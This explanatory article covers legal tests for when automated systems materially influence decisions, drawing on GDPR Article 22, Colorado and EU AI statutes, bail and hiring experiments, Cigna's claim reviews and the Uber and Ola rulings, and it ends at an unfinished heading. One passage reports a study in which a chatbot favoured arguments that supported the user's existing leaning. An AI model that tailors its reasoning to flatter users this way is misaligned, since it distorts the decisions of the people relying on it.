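# Legal Tests for When an Automated System Materially Influences a Decision

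## What an influence test is and why laws use one

An influence test is a legal rule for deciding whether an automated system influences a decision enough for legal duties to apply. These tests appear in data protection law, newer statutes on artificial intelligence (AI), medical device regulation and banking supervision. If a system meets the test, the organisation behind it may have to tell people about it, audit it, or let them ask for a human reviewer; otherwise, the organisation usually has no duties under that law. Whether the duties apply can therefore depend on the meaning of short phrases such as "based solely on" and "materially influence", and regulators, companies and scholars disagree about most of them.

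Suppose a lender buys software that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. An employee opens the file of an applicant who scored 38, looks at the score and refuses the loan. The employee formally made the decision, but if the employee refuses everyone who scores under 40, the manager who chose that cutoff has a better claim to having made it, and so perhaps does the company that chose what would raise a score. Lawyers call that company the developer or provider, and the lender the deployer. The score is the system's output, a term that also covers rankings, classifications, recommendations, summaries and actions.

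Laws use an influence test so that somebody owes the applicant an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the logic, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally do not have that information. The court avoided this result by treating the score as a decision in its own right where lenders draw strongly on it.

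### Where in the process a system can act

The employee's refusal is one moment in a longer process, and software can do work at every stage of it:

1. Collecting data. The software pulls payment records and account histories.
2. Sorting cases. It sends some applications down a fast track and others to a fraud team. This is routing.
3. Producing an output, here the score.
4. Human judgment. The employee weighs the score against the rest of the file. Even here the software may choose what appears at the top of the screen, or fill in a refusal that the employee only has to confirm.
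5. Carrying out the result. It sends the refusal letter or pays out the loan. This is execution.

Engineers made similar distinctions long before most of these laws existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions within one system. So the question of whether a process is automated often has no single answer. For example, a lender may gather data and send letters automatically, while an underwriter spends an hour judging the application.

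The mix of automated and human steps can also differ from one person to the next. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing. If the checks produce a hit, officials take over. Binns and Veale (2021) point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that an early automated step in a multi-stage process can rule out an outcome that the person at the end could otherwise have chosen. A statute that refers to "the decision" assumes that it is made at one point, but in practice it may be made at several.

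### Two questions that laws combine

How serious a decision is and how much an automated system influences it are separate matters, and every regime has to deal with both. A spam filter acts entirely alone, but hardly anyone thinks people need a right to appeal its decisions. A judge who glances at a risk score before sentencing is making a very serious decision, but the score may have little influence on it.

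Most laws set one condition on how serious the decision is and another on the system's part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) also sets both conditions. Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the statute applies only to a "consequential decision", meaning one about access, eligibility, selection, pay or material terms in a listed field such as housing, lending or health care. The technology must also "materially influence" that decision.

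The law itself sometimes confuses a system's weight in a decision with its effect on the person. In OQ's case, the CJEU had to find that the score affected her significantly, but it relied on evidence of the score's weight, namely that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Conversely, the EU AI Act treats a small part in the decision as a sign of low risk. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, worries that this suggests fundamental rights are safe whenever a system does not dominate the decision. The inference is reasonable for an individual loan but gets weaker as the stakes rise, since a slight influence toward refusing asylum can matter more than a strong influence toward refusing a store card.

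### What a test can look at

Laws measure the system's part through quite different facts, and the loan employee fares differently under each.

The oldest trigger is a solely automated decision, which is one made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 therefore still applies to a lender if a person merely passes the score along. According to Palmiotto, the European guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to influence the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Colorado uses a similar idea for another purpose, letting applicants request "meaningful human review" after a bad outcome. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says this requires a trained reviewer with the power to override, who looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output.

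An influence test depends on how much the score affected the result, whether or not an employee was involved. Colorado's version, as Mayer Brown (2026) describes it, requires the output to be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. It plainly covers an employee who refuses everyone with a score under 40. Harder cases require estimating the output's counterfactual influence, which is how many decisions would have been different without it.

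The EU AI Act's test depends mainly on the type of task. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves work a human has already finished. The test uses the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems that do profiling, such as credit scoring systems, never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

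US rules on medical software depend partly on whether the clinician can check the output. A similar test for lending would depend on whether the employee could see why the applicant scored 38 and judge whether the reasons were good. Bank supervisors care about a model's materiality, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on it. By that measure, a score used for a million loans deserves close testing even if every employee uses it thoughtfully.

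These choices affect who can apply the test, and when. A provider can describe a system's task before selling the system, but nobody can know how much weight employees give a score until they start using it. By then, the deployer holds the evidence and has an interest in the test's outcome.

### What the threshold is for, and two ways to get it wrong

Colorado's basic definition shows why a law needs a threshold. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, which would include a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by income. The legislature therefore excluded some products by name, including spell-checking and spreadsheets, as PPC Land reports in *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). Excluding products by name is not enough, because the same hiring software may schedule interviews for one employer and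 rank candidates for another. The influence test is applied to the remaining uses, so that requirements for notices, reviews and record-keeping apply where a system could hurt someone.

A test can err by covering harmless tools. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) makes this complaint about Colorado's law, arguing that "non-de minimis" is a much lower bar than California's "replace or substantially replace". It wants a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law wherever a human "retains full decision authority". CCIA's worry about trivial uses is fair, but its presumption would cover far more than those. For example, the employee who refuses everyone scoring under 40 retains full authority but never uses it.

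An influence test can also make the opposite error and miss harmful tools. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave the higher levels more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto notes that applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to fail. This pattern casts doubt on the Home Office's answer, but it does not prove that the software caused the refusals, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. A later Home Office tool rated couples red or green to find sham marriages. Couples it rated high risk could face interviews, home visits and delays of up to seventy days, although an official made every formal decision.

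An influence test that depends on the wrong fact can cover harmless uses of automation and also miss harmful ones, so making it stricter may not simply trade one error for the other. On Palmiotto's reading, Article 22 covers a residence permit that a computer grants automatically, which does little harm to anyone, but not the flag that sends officials to a couple's home.

### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

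The human-absence trigger comes from France. In the 1970s a news report revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link official records on every citizen through a single identifier, and the scandal led to a data protection law. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the government's 1976 bill would have barred any court or administrative decision assessing human behaviour that was based solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the rule to private decisions and made it stricter for courts. The parliamentary report behind these changes mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", but admitted that human judges err too.

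The final text, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), sets two thresholds that differ by one word. An automated profile may not be the sole basis (*seul fondement*) of an administrative or private decision. The rule for court decisions omits *seul*, so a profile may not be a basis for them at all. The text allows less machine influence over court decisions, the graver kind, and it links influence to gravity more carefully than many later laws do. The next article gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used against them.

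Few countries copied the French rule until the EU put a version into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. That article gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" that evaluated them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the European Commission's reasons. One was that people lose any say when institutions judge them by their "data shadow". Another was that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, a tendency now called automation bias.

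The second reason is hard to reconcile with the word "solely". When someone gives a score too much weight, a human is still involved, so the decision is not "solely" automated if the word is read literally. Bygrave argued for a looser reading, under which a decision still counts as solely automated if a person signs it without actively assessing the result. He pointed out that people write the programs, so almost nothing would qualify on the strictest reading. In 2014 the European Parliament proposed that significant profiling measures could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the GDPR's final text dropped "predominantly".

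Later regimes chose other triggers. Colorado's takes effect on 1 January 2027, provided that the state's attorney general finishes the required rules by then.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties that follow |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing" | Prohibition with three exceptions; human intervention; a chance to contest; information about the logic |
| California ADMT regulations | Technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Notice before use; opt-out, with exceptions; access to information about the system's use |
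| New York City hiring law | Tool used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making | Yearly independent bias audit; published summary; notice to candidates |
| Colorado ADMT Act | Output used to "materially influence" a consequential decision | Notice; explanation after an adverse outcome; correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk use, unless the Article 6(3) exception applies | Data quality, documentation, human oversight and conformity assessment; explanation to affected people |
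| FDA guidance on clinical software | Clinician cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation | Medical device regulation, which can include review before sale |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Materiality of the model to the bank | Validation, monitoring and governance in proportion |
| Canada's directive for federal agencies | System assists or replaces an official's judgment | Impact assessment; safeguards that increase with the impact level |

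## How a system's output changes human decisions, and how to measure it

A score influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that other decision, so companies and regulators tend to rely on figures they can count, such as how often employees agree with the software. But employees can agree with the software often without being influenced by it, because they might have made the same decisions anyway.

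### Influence and agreement

Counterfactual influence is the probability that the output changes the decision:

Influence = P(D with output ≠ D without output)

Here D is the decision a given person makes on a given case. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the software's answer. The override rate is one minus the agreement rate, so it adds no information.

Suppose two lending offices each decide 1,000 applications, and both match the software's recommendation 95% of the time. In the first office, the software changed 30 refusals to approvals and 90 approvals to refusals. In the second, it changed only 10 decisions, because the employees would have made nearly all the same decisions without it.

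| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the software | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that the score changed | 120 | 10 |
| Decisions that would have matched without the score | 830 | 940 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Counterfactual influence | 12% | 1% |

The third row assumes that every changed decision moved toward the software's answer. If the choice is yes or no, any changed decision turns a match with the software's answer into a mismatch, or the reverse. Influence is therefore at least as large as the rise in agreement from showing employees the output, which is 12 points in the first office (95 minus 83). It is larger if some employees react against the software. Comparing approval rates would work less well because changes in opposite directions cancel out, which is why the first office approved only 60 fewer applications than it otherwise would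 have.

The banks' near-automatic refusals in OQ's case suggest that the system's output strongly influenced them, but taken alone they show only that the banks' decisions agreed with the output. The pattern would be the same if bank staff would have refused the same people without it.

The formula also requires choosing D. If software sends an applicant's file to a fraud team that never sees a score, a test of whether scores sway the team will find no effect, even if the referral hurt the applicant's chances.

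### Recording a judgment before showing the output

The most direct way to estimate influence is to ask people for a judgment, show them the output, and then ask for a final decision. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, did this with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw one of two fixed AI recommendations (aggressive or conservative), and could then revise their choice. Of the participants, 81% revised it, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested adjustment.

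Some of those people might have revised anyway because the experiment invited them to. Choi and colleagues assigned the two recommendations at random, so they could account for this by comparing the groups. The groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. This figure, called the pass-through, suits decisions about amounts, such as the size of a loan, where counting changed decisions would treat small and large adjustments alike. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation had no detectable effect on the pass-through.

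Asking people for a judgment before showing them the system's output roughly doubles the number of judgments they make, and it can also change the influence being measured. Someone who has already written down an answer may defend it. Earlier research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that prompting people to deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although they like the experience less. A lender that asks for a first judgment may therefore be reducing its score's influence. That would be good for applicants, but it would make the estimate a poor guide to the score's influence in offices that skip this step.

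A comparison group that gets no advice helps separate these effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give. However, that choice depends partly on personal values, and advice may more easily influence an employee judging a stranger from a file.

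The influence of chatbots is also difficult to measure because their output depends on what the user has already said. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision problem. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. An employee who hints at a refusal may therefore get reasons to refuse, and will appear to agree with the system whether or not the conversation affected the decision. To measure the chatbot's influence, an office would have to record the employee's first judgment where the chatbot cannot access it.

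### Withholding the output from some cases

Another approach is to hide the output in some cases and compare the results. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study racial bias in résumé screening. In the study, 528 people recruited online had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two White and two non-White candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly weaker, so choosing three of the four stronger candidates always favoured one racial group. Everyone did the first round without recommendations. In later rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which were either neutral or biased to different degrees. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 screening decisions.

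For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose a White majority 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. Each set of recommendations therefore changed at least 40% of decisions. When the system had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the system did. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted toward them.

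This setup is close to a best case for influence. The main candidates were deliberately similar, so the recommendation could settle a near tie, and there was little time to look for other reasons to choose between them.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much weaker reliance among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an arithmetic task or in repaying a loan. About a third had no AI support, about a third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a generic AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans.

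Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The generic AI still shifted choices against Italians and, less clearly, against women. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

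The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The professionals had money at stake, and they compared applicants with visibly different incomes, education and interview scores, which gave them other reasons to choose. But neither experiment gives much support for measuring a tool's influence by asking employees whether they rely on it. In the European study, how much people said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

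Courts have allowed a similar test on real cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received this recommendation in a randomly selected subset of hearings. The researchers calculated it for every hearing, so they could also measure how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge had not seen it.

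| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Most of the decisions that matched the recommendation would have matched it even if the judge had not seen it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points), so it changed at least about that share of decisions. The use of cash bail barely changed overall, because the recommendation moved some decisions toward bail and others away from it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, had found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

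Agreement figures are easy to misread, even with a trial like this available. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, says that judges followed the recommendations they were shown 70% of the time. But in the trial's published counts, 70% is how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

Withholding the output is the cleanest way to measure its influence, but some people's cases will go ahead without information that might have helped them. The method also needs many cases. Even with 1,891 hearings, the plausible range for the Dane County increase is about 2 to 10 points. Employees who have used a score for years may have learned to judge cases in a similar way, in which case hiding it briefly will understate its influence. The result is also an average for the office, so it doesn't show whether the score changed the outcome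 of a particular applicant's case, which is usually what the applicant wants to know.

Older studies of criminal risk scores mostly found modest effects. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory experiment in which participants changed 7% of their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice. It also describes a 2019 meta-analysis, covering 22 observational studies, that found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

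### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

An office that will not hide scores from its decision-makers may still be able to measure the software's effect by comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff. If the software recommends refusal below 40, applicants who score 39 and 41 are probably much alike, but only those who score 39 get the recommendation. A sudden jump in refusals just below 40 is evidence that the recommendation affected decisions.

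Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this idea to study bail in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for everyone whose predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright measured how much the jump in bail decisions at the line between moderate and high risk grew after the policy began. The size of the jump alone would have been misleading because other relevant things also changed at that line, as they had before the policy.

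Albright also had to account for the policy's instruction that judges consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. She looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the prediction changed but the recommendation did not, and estimated that judges had already used the predictions in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she concluded that the recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% for cases near the line.

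The result distinguishes predictions from recommendations, which many laws treat as the same kind of output. Albright also looked at defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom a judge learns nothing new from a low risk score. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. Her explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. If she is right, adding the words "recommend refusal" to a score could increase its influence without adding any information about the applicant.

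This approach needs no experiment, but it requires detailed records, a sharp cut-off, and a way to rule out the effects of anything else that changes at the cut-off. It also covers only cases near the cut-off. The employee in the earlier example may be undecided about an applicant who scored 39 but would have refused one who scored 5 even without seeing the score, so influence near the cut-off is weak evidence of influence across the whole office.

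A measurement of a system's influence in one year may not hold in the next. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. *Man and machine* also cites a study of sentencing in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. A system's influence can therefore rise above or fall below a legal threshold without any change to its software.

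### Review time and the Cigna claims

Offices can also record how long a person spends on each case. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that a system called PXDX let doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, reject claims without opening the patient's file. Insurance rules require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

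At that rate, doctors would spend about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the company used the system to reject claims quickly. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. Two members sued Cigna in California, alleging that doctors rejected claims "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time", HealthLeaders reported.

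If the figures are right, nobody exercised medical judgment on most of these claims. How much PXDX influenced the outcomes depends on what Cigna would have done without it, which the figures don't show. A later article republished by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance, describes company dashboards that allowed four minutes for some other kinds of review. At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours. Without PXDX, Cigna might well have paid many of them rather than hire doctors to read the files, in which case the system's influence was very large. If doctors would instead have read every file, the influence could be smaller, since some of the claims may have deserved refusal.

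Very short reviews are good evidence that human involvement was nominal. Long reviews are much weaker evidence that it was substantive, because a person can spend ten minutes looking for reasons to support the system's answer.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Laws that require human oversight assume that reviewers can recognise a bad output and will act on it. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm, because they can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

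Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before using it. The agency would then need approval through a democratic public review. Green also told the *Financial Times* that oversight faces a practical obstacle because overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

The résumé experiment supports him, at least for quick decisions between similar candidates. In a commentary for Brookings, its researchers wrote that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough, because people could not adequately identify and correct the system's bias. Explanations are not a reliable remedy either, because they can make people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, according to research summarised in *Is That Clear?*. Giving people sources seems more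 promising, since it can help them reject a language model's wrong answers.

Still, some reviewers do correct errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* reports that the study covered only 62 judges, so this successful group was about six people. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive of misconduct.

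Dane County is a more favourable example. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it automatically would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge. The judge's freedom to override the tool protected defendants there from unnecessary cash bail. Green's general claim about human ability is therefore too strong for some courts, but his demand for evidence holds up. Judges who improve on an algorithm and judges who make its decisions worse can both override it, so the power to override is weak evidence that oversight works.

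### Influence without harm, and harm without much influence

A system that changes many decisions may be improving them. In the first lending office, the score turned 90 approvals into refusals. If most of those applicants would have defaulted, the refusals spared the lender losses and the applicants debts they could not repay, but the same 12% influence did real damage if most would have repaid.

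The European professionals earned less because they resisted the AI. Bankers with the generic system earned an average of 110 points from the loans they chose to make, but would have earned 120 by following its recommendations. Following the fair system's recommendations would also have earned bankers more than their own choices did, by a smaller margin. But the generic system, unlike the fair one, favoured men and Germans, so stronger influence would have improved predictions and increased discrimination. In the pension experiment, the recommendations substantially changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return relative to that risk, so the influence was neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful.

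Harm is harder to measure than influence because some outcomes can't be observed. A lender does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court does not find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Randomly withholding the system's recommendation from the judge partly solves this problem. Every defendant who would have behaved well after release either gets a signature bond, and the court sees the good behaviour, or gets cash bail unnecessarily. Random assignment makes the number of such defendants about equal in two groups of the same size. So if more defendants in one group were released on a signature bond and behaved well, fewer in that group must have been given cash bail unnecessarily. This let Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation,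 although they could not observe either rate directly. The recommendation changed at least about one decision in twenty, but the judge's overall error rate stayed the same.

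## GDPR Article 22 and UK law: was a human meaningfully involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The test is therefore mostly whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision, which a lender can usually show, or claim to show, by describing its procedures. The article does not require anyone to measure how much the system influenced the decision.

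### The decision and its effects

The GDPR does not define "decision", so regulators have had to separate decisions from the analysis that comes before them. Their main guide is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often called WP251, by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018. WP251 gives the example of a data broker that sorts people into market segments and sells the results. The broker is profiling people, but whether it also makes automated decisions about them depends on the circumstances. Conversely, a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence is an automated decision that need not involve profiling.

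A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a contract, denying child benefit or refusing entry to a country. Article 22 also covers decisions with effects about as serious. The Working Party considers whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting or permanent effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places can all qualify.

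Targeted advertising usually falls outside Article 22, but the guidelines make an exception for cases such as repeated advertisements for high-interest loans aimed at someone in financial difficulty. The same advertising software can therefore be covered for one person and not for another. This is sensible because the harm depends on the person, but it makes the article hard to apply before the software is in use.

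### A prohibition with three exceptions

The Working Party treated Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. It rejected the alternative reading, under which a company might argue that because the article grants a "right", it can automate any decision until somebody objects. The Working Party relied partly on Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which lists the situations where such automated decisions "should be allowed". The list would be unnecessary if they were allowed anyway. In OQ's case, the CJEU later read the article as a prohibition too. This protects people who never learn that software refused them and so cannot object.

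The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

A lender would probably rely on the contract exception. The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, so the lender would have to show that no less intrusive method would be effective. But the example in the guidelines is fairly generous. An employer that gets tens of thousands of applications for a job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones, because people could not practically read them all. The number that people can read depends on how many staff the employer pays to do it, so a company can create some of the necessity itself by keeping its staff small.

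If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. In all three cases, the company must tell people that it makes decisions this way, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. A company can use special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

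### What counts as a meaningful review

Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Having an employee click a button is therefore not enough, although it would be if "solely" were read literally. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated.

Each condition excludes a different kind of nominal review. An employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score lacks authority, and one who does not understand what the score measures probably lacks competence. Someone whose screen shows only the score cannot consider the relevant data. The employee who refuses everyone scoring under 40 might meet all three conditions on paper but has no actual influence on the result, so those refusals remain solely automated.

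The human review must also come before the decision is sent out. In comments on a draft of the guidelines, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) asked the Working Party to distinguish more clearly between a person who uses an automated profile and an algorithm that decides alone. The draft described the second case as a loan decision sent out "without any meaningful human input". The final version refers instead to the lack of any "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". A refusal is therefore still solely automated if a person reviews it only on appeal, after it has been sent.

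Under the guidelines, companies should also record how much humans are involved in a decision, and at what stage. This record belongs in the data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data they use. The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate. An employee who reads every file and changes one decision in a hundred has some influence on the results, but the guidelines do not settle whether that is enough to count as meaningful involvement.

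Public bodies often use software to choose whom to investigate. In advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted automated risk selection without a specific law if an official then assesses the case with meaningful human intervention. The public body must first examine and deal with the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. The advice treats the official's assessment as the main protection, but selection can itself impose burdens, such as the home visits and delays in the UK's sham-marriage checks.

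### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers mostly wanted information about how the companies' software had treated them. Metikoš (2023) notes that the right to useful information about the logic of a decision concerns decisions covered by Article 22. The court therefore had to decide whether the software's decisions were solely automated, even though the drivers were not asking it to ban them.

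One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the drivers lost significant income and Uber never heard their side. Uber argued that its software only detected signs of fraud and that its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes a process with two risk-team employees and internal protocols. In 2021 the district court had accepted that people made these decisions.

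The appeal court did not accept it, because Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or count of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The guidelines do not require such a conversation, but its absence is good evidence of a weak review. A driver may be able to explain a long detour, and a reviewer who never hears the explanation has little evidence beyond the software's flag.

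The court found Uber's evidence inadequate and did not have to decide that the employees always agreed with the software. A company with better records of the same work might have won. This gives companies a useful incentive to keep records, but notes in a file can also make a superficial review look thorough.

Besides deactivation, the processes that counted included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores, according to *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023). Nobody seriously disputed that software did much of this alone, so the argument was often about whether the effects were significant.

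Courts have differed on whether Uber's ride matching significantly affects drivers. The system groups available drivers and passengers into batches and pairs them. The law firm De Clercq reports that the district court found some influence on the drivers' contracts with Uber, but not a significant effect. The appeal court disagreed. A single ride is worth little to a driver, but the system allocates all of them, so its combined effect on income is much larger.

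In the Ola case, drivers wanted information about their fraud probability scores, their earnings profiles and the allocation of rides. WageIndicator reports that the court ordered Ola to give them enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. A company also could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber was slow to comply with the order against it, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the UK.

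A regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied the prohibition in August 2026, fining Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after 171 French drivers complained through the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French data protection authority (CNIL), which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Even temporary suspensions had significant effects, because drivers could not earn money through Uber while suspended.

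Uber disputes part of this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it understates how many people the case concerns. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and no court has given a final ruling.

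The foundation WIE International goes further in a Dutch collective action, claiming that Uber breaks the prohibition whenever software sets a driver's pay for a ride or decides which driver is offered the ride. If the claim succeeds, Uber would need one of the three exceptions to cover these decisions. It makes them continuously, and having a human review each one would be nearly impossible.

### The UK's 2025 Act

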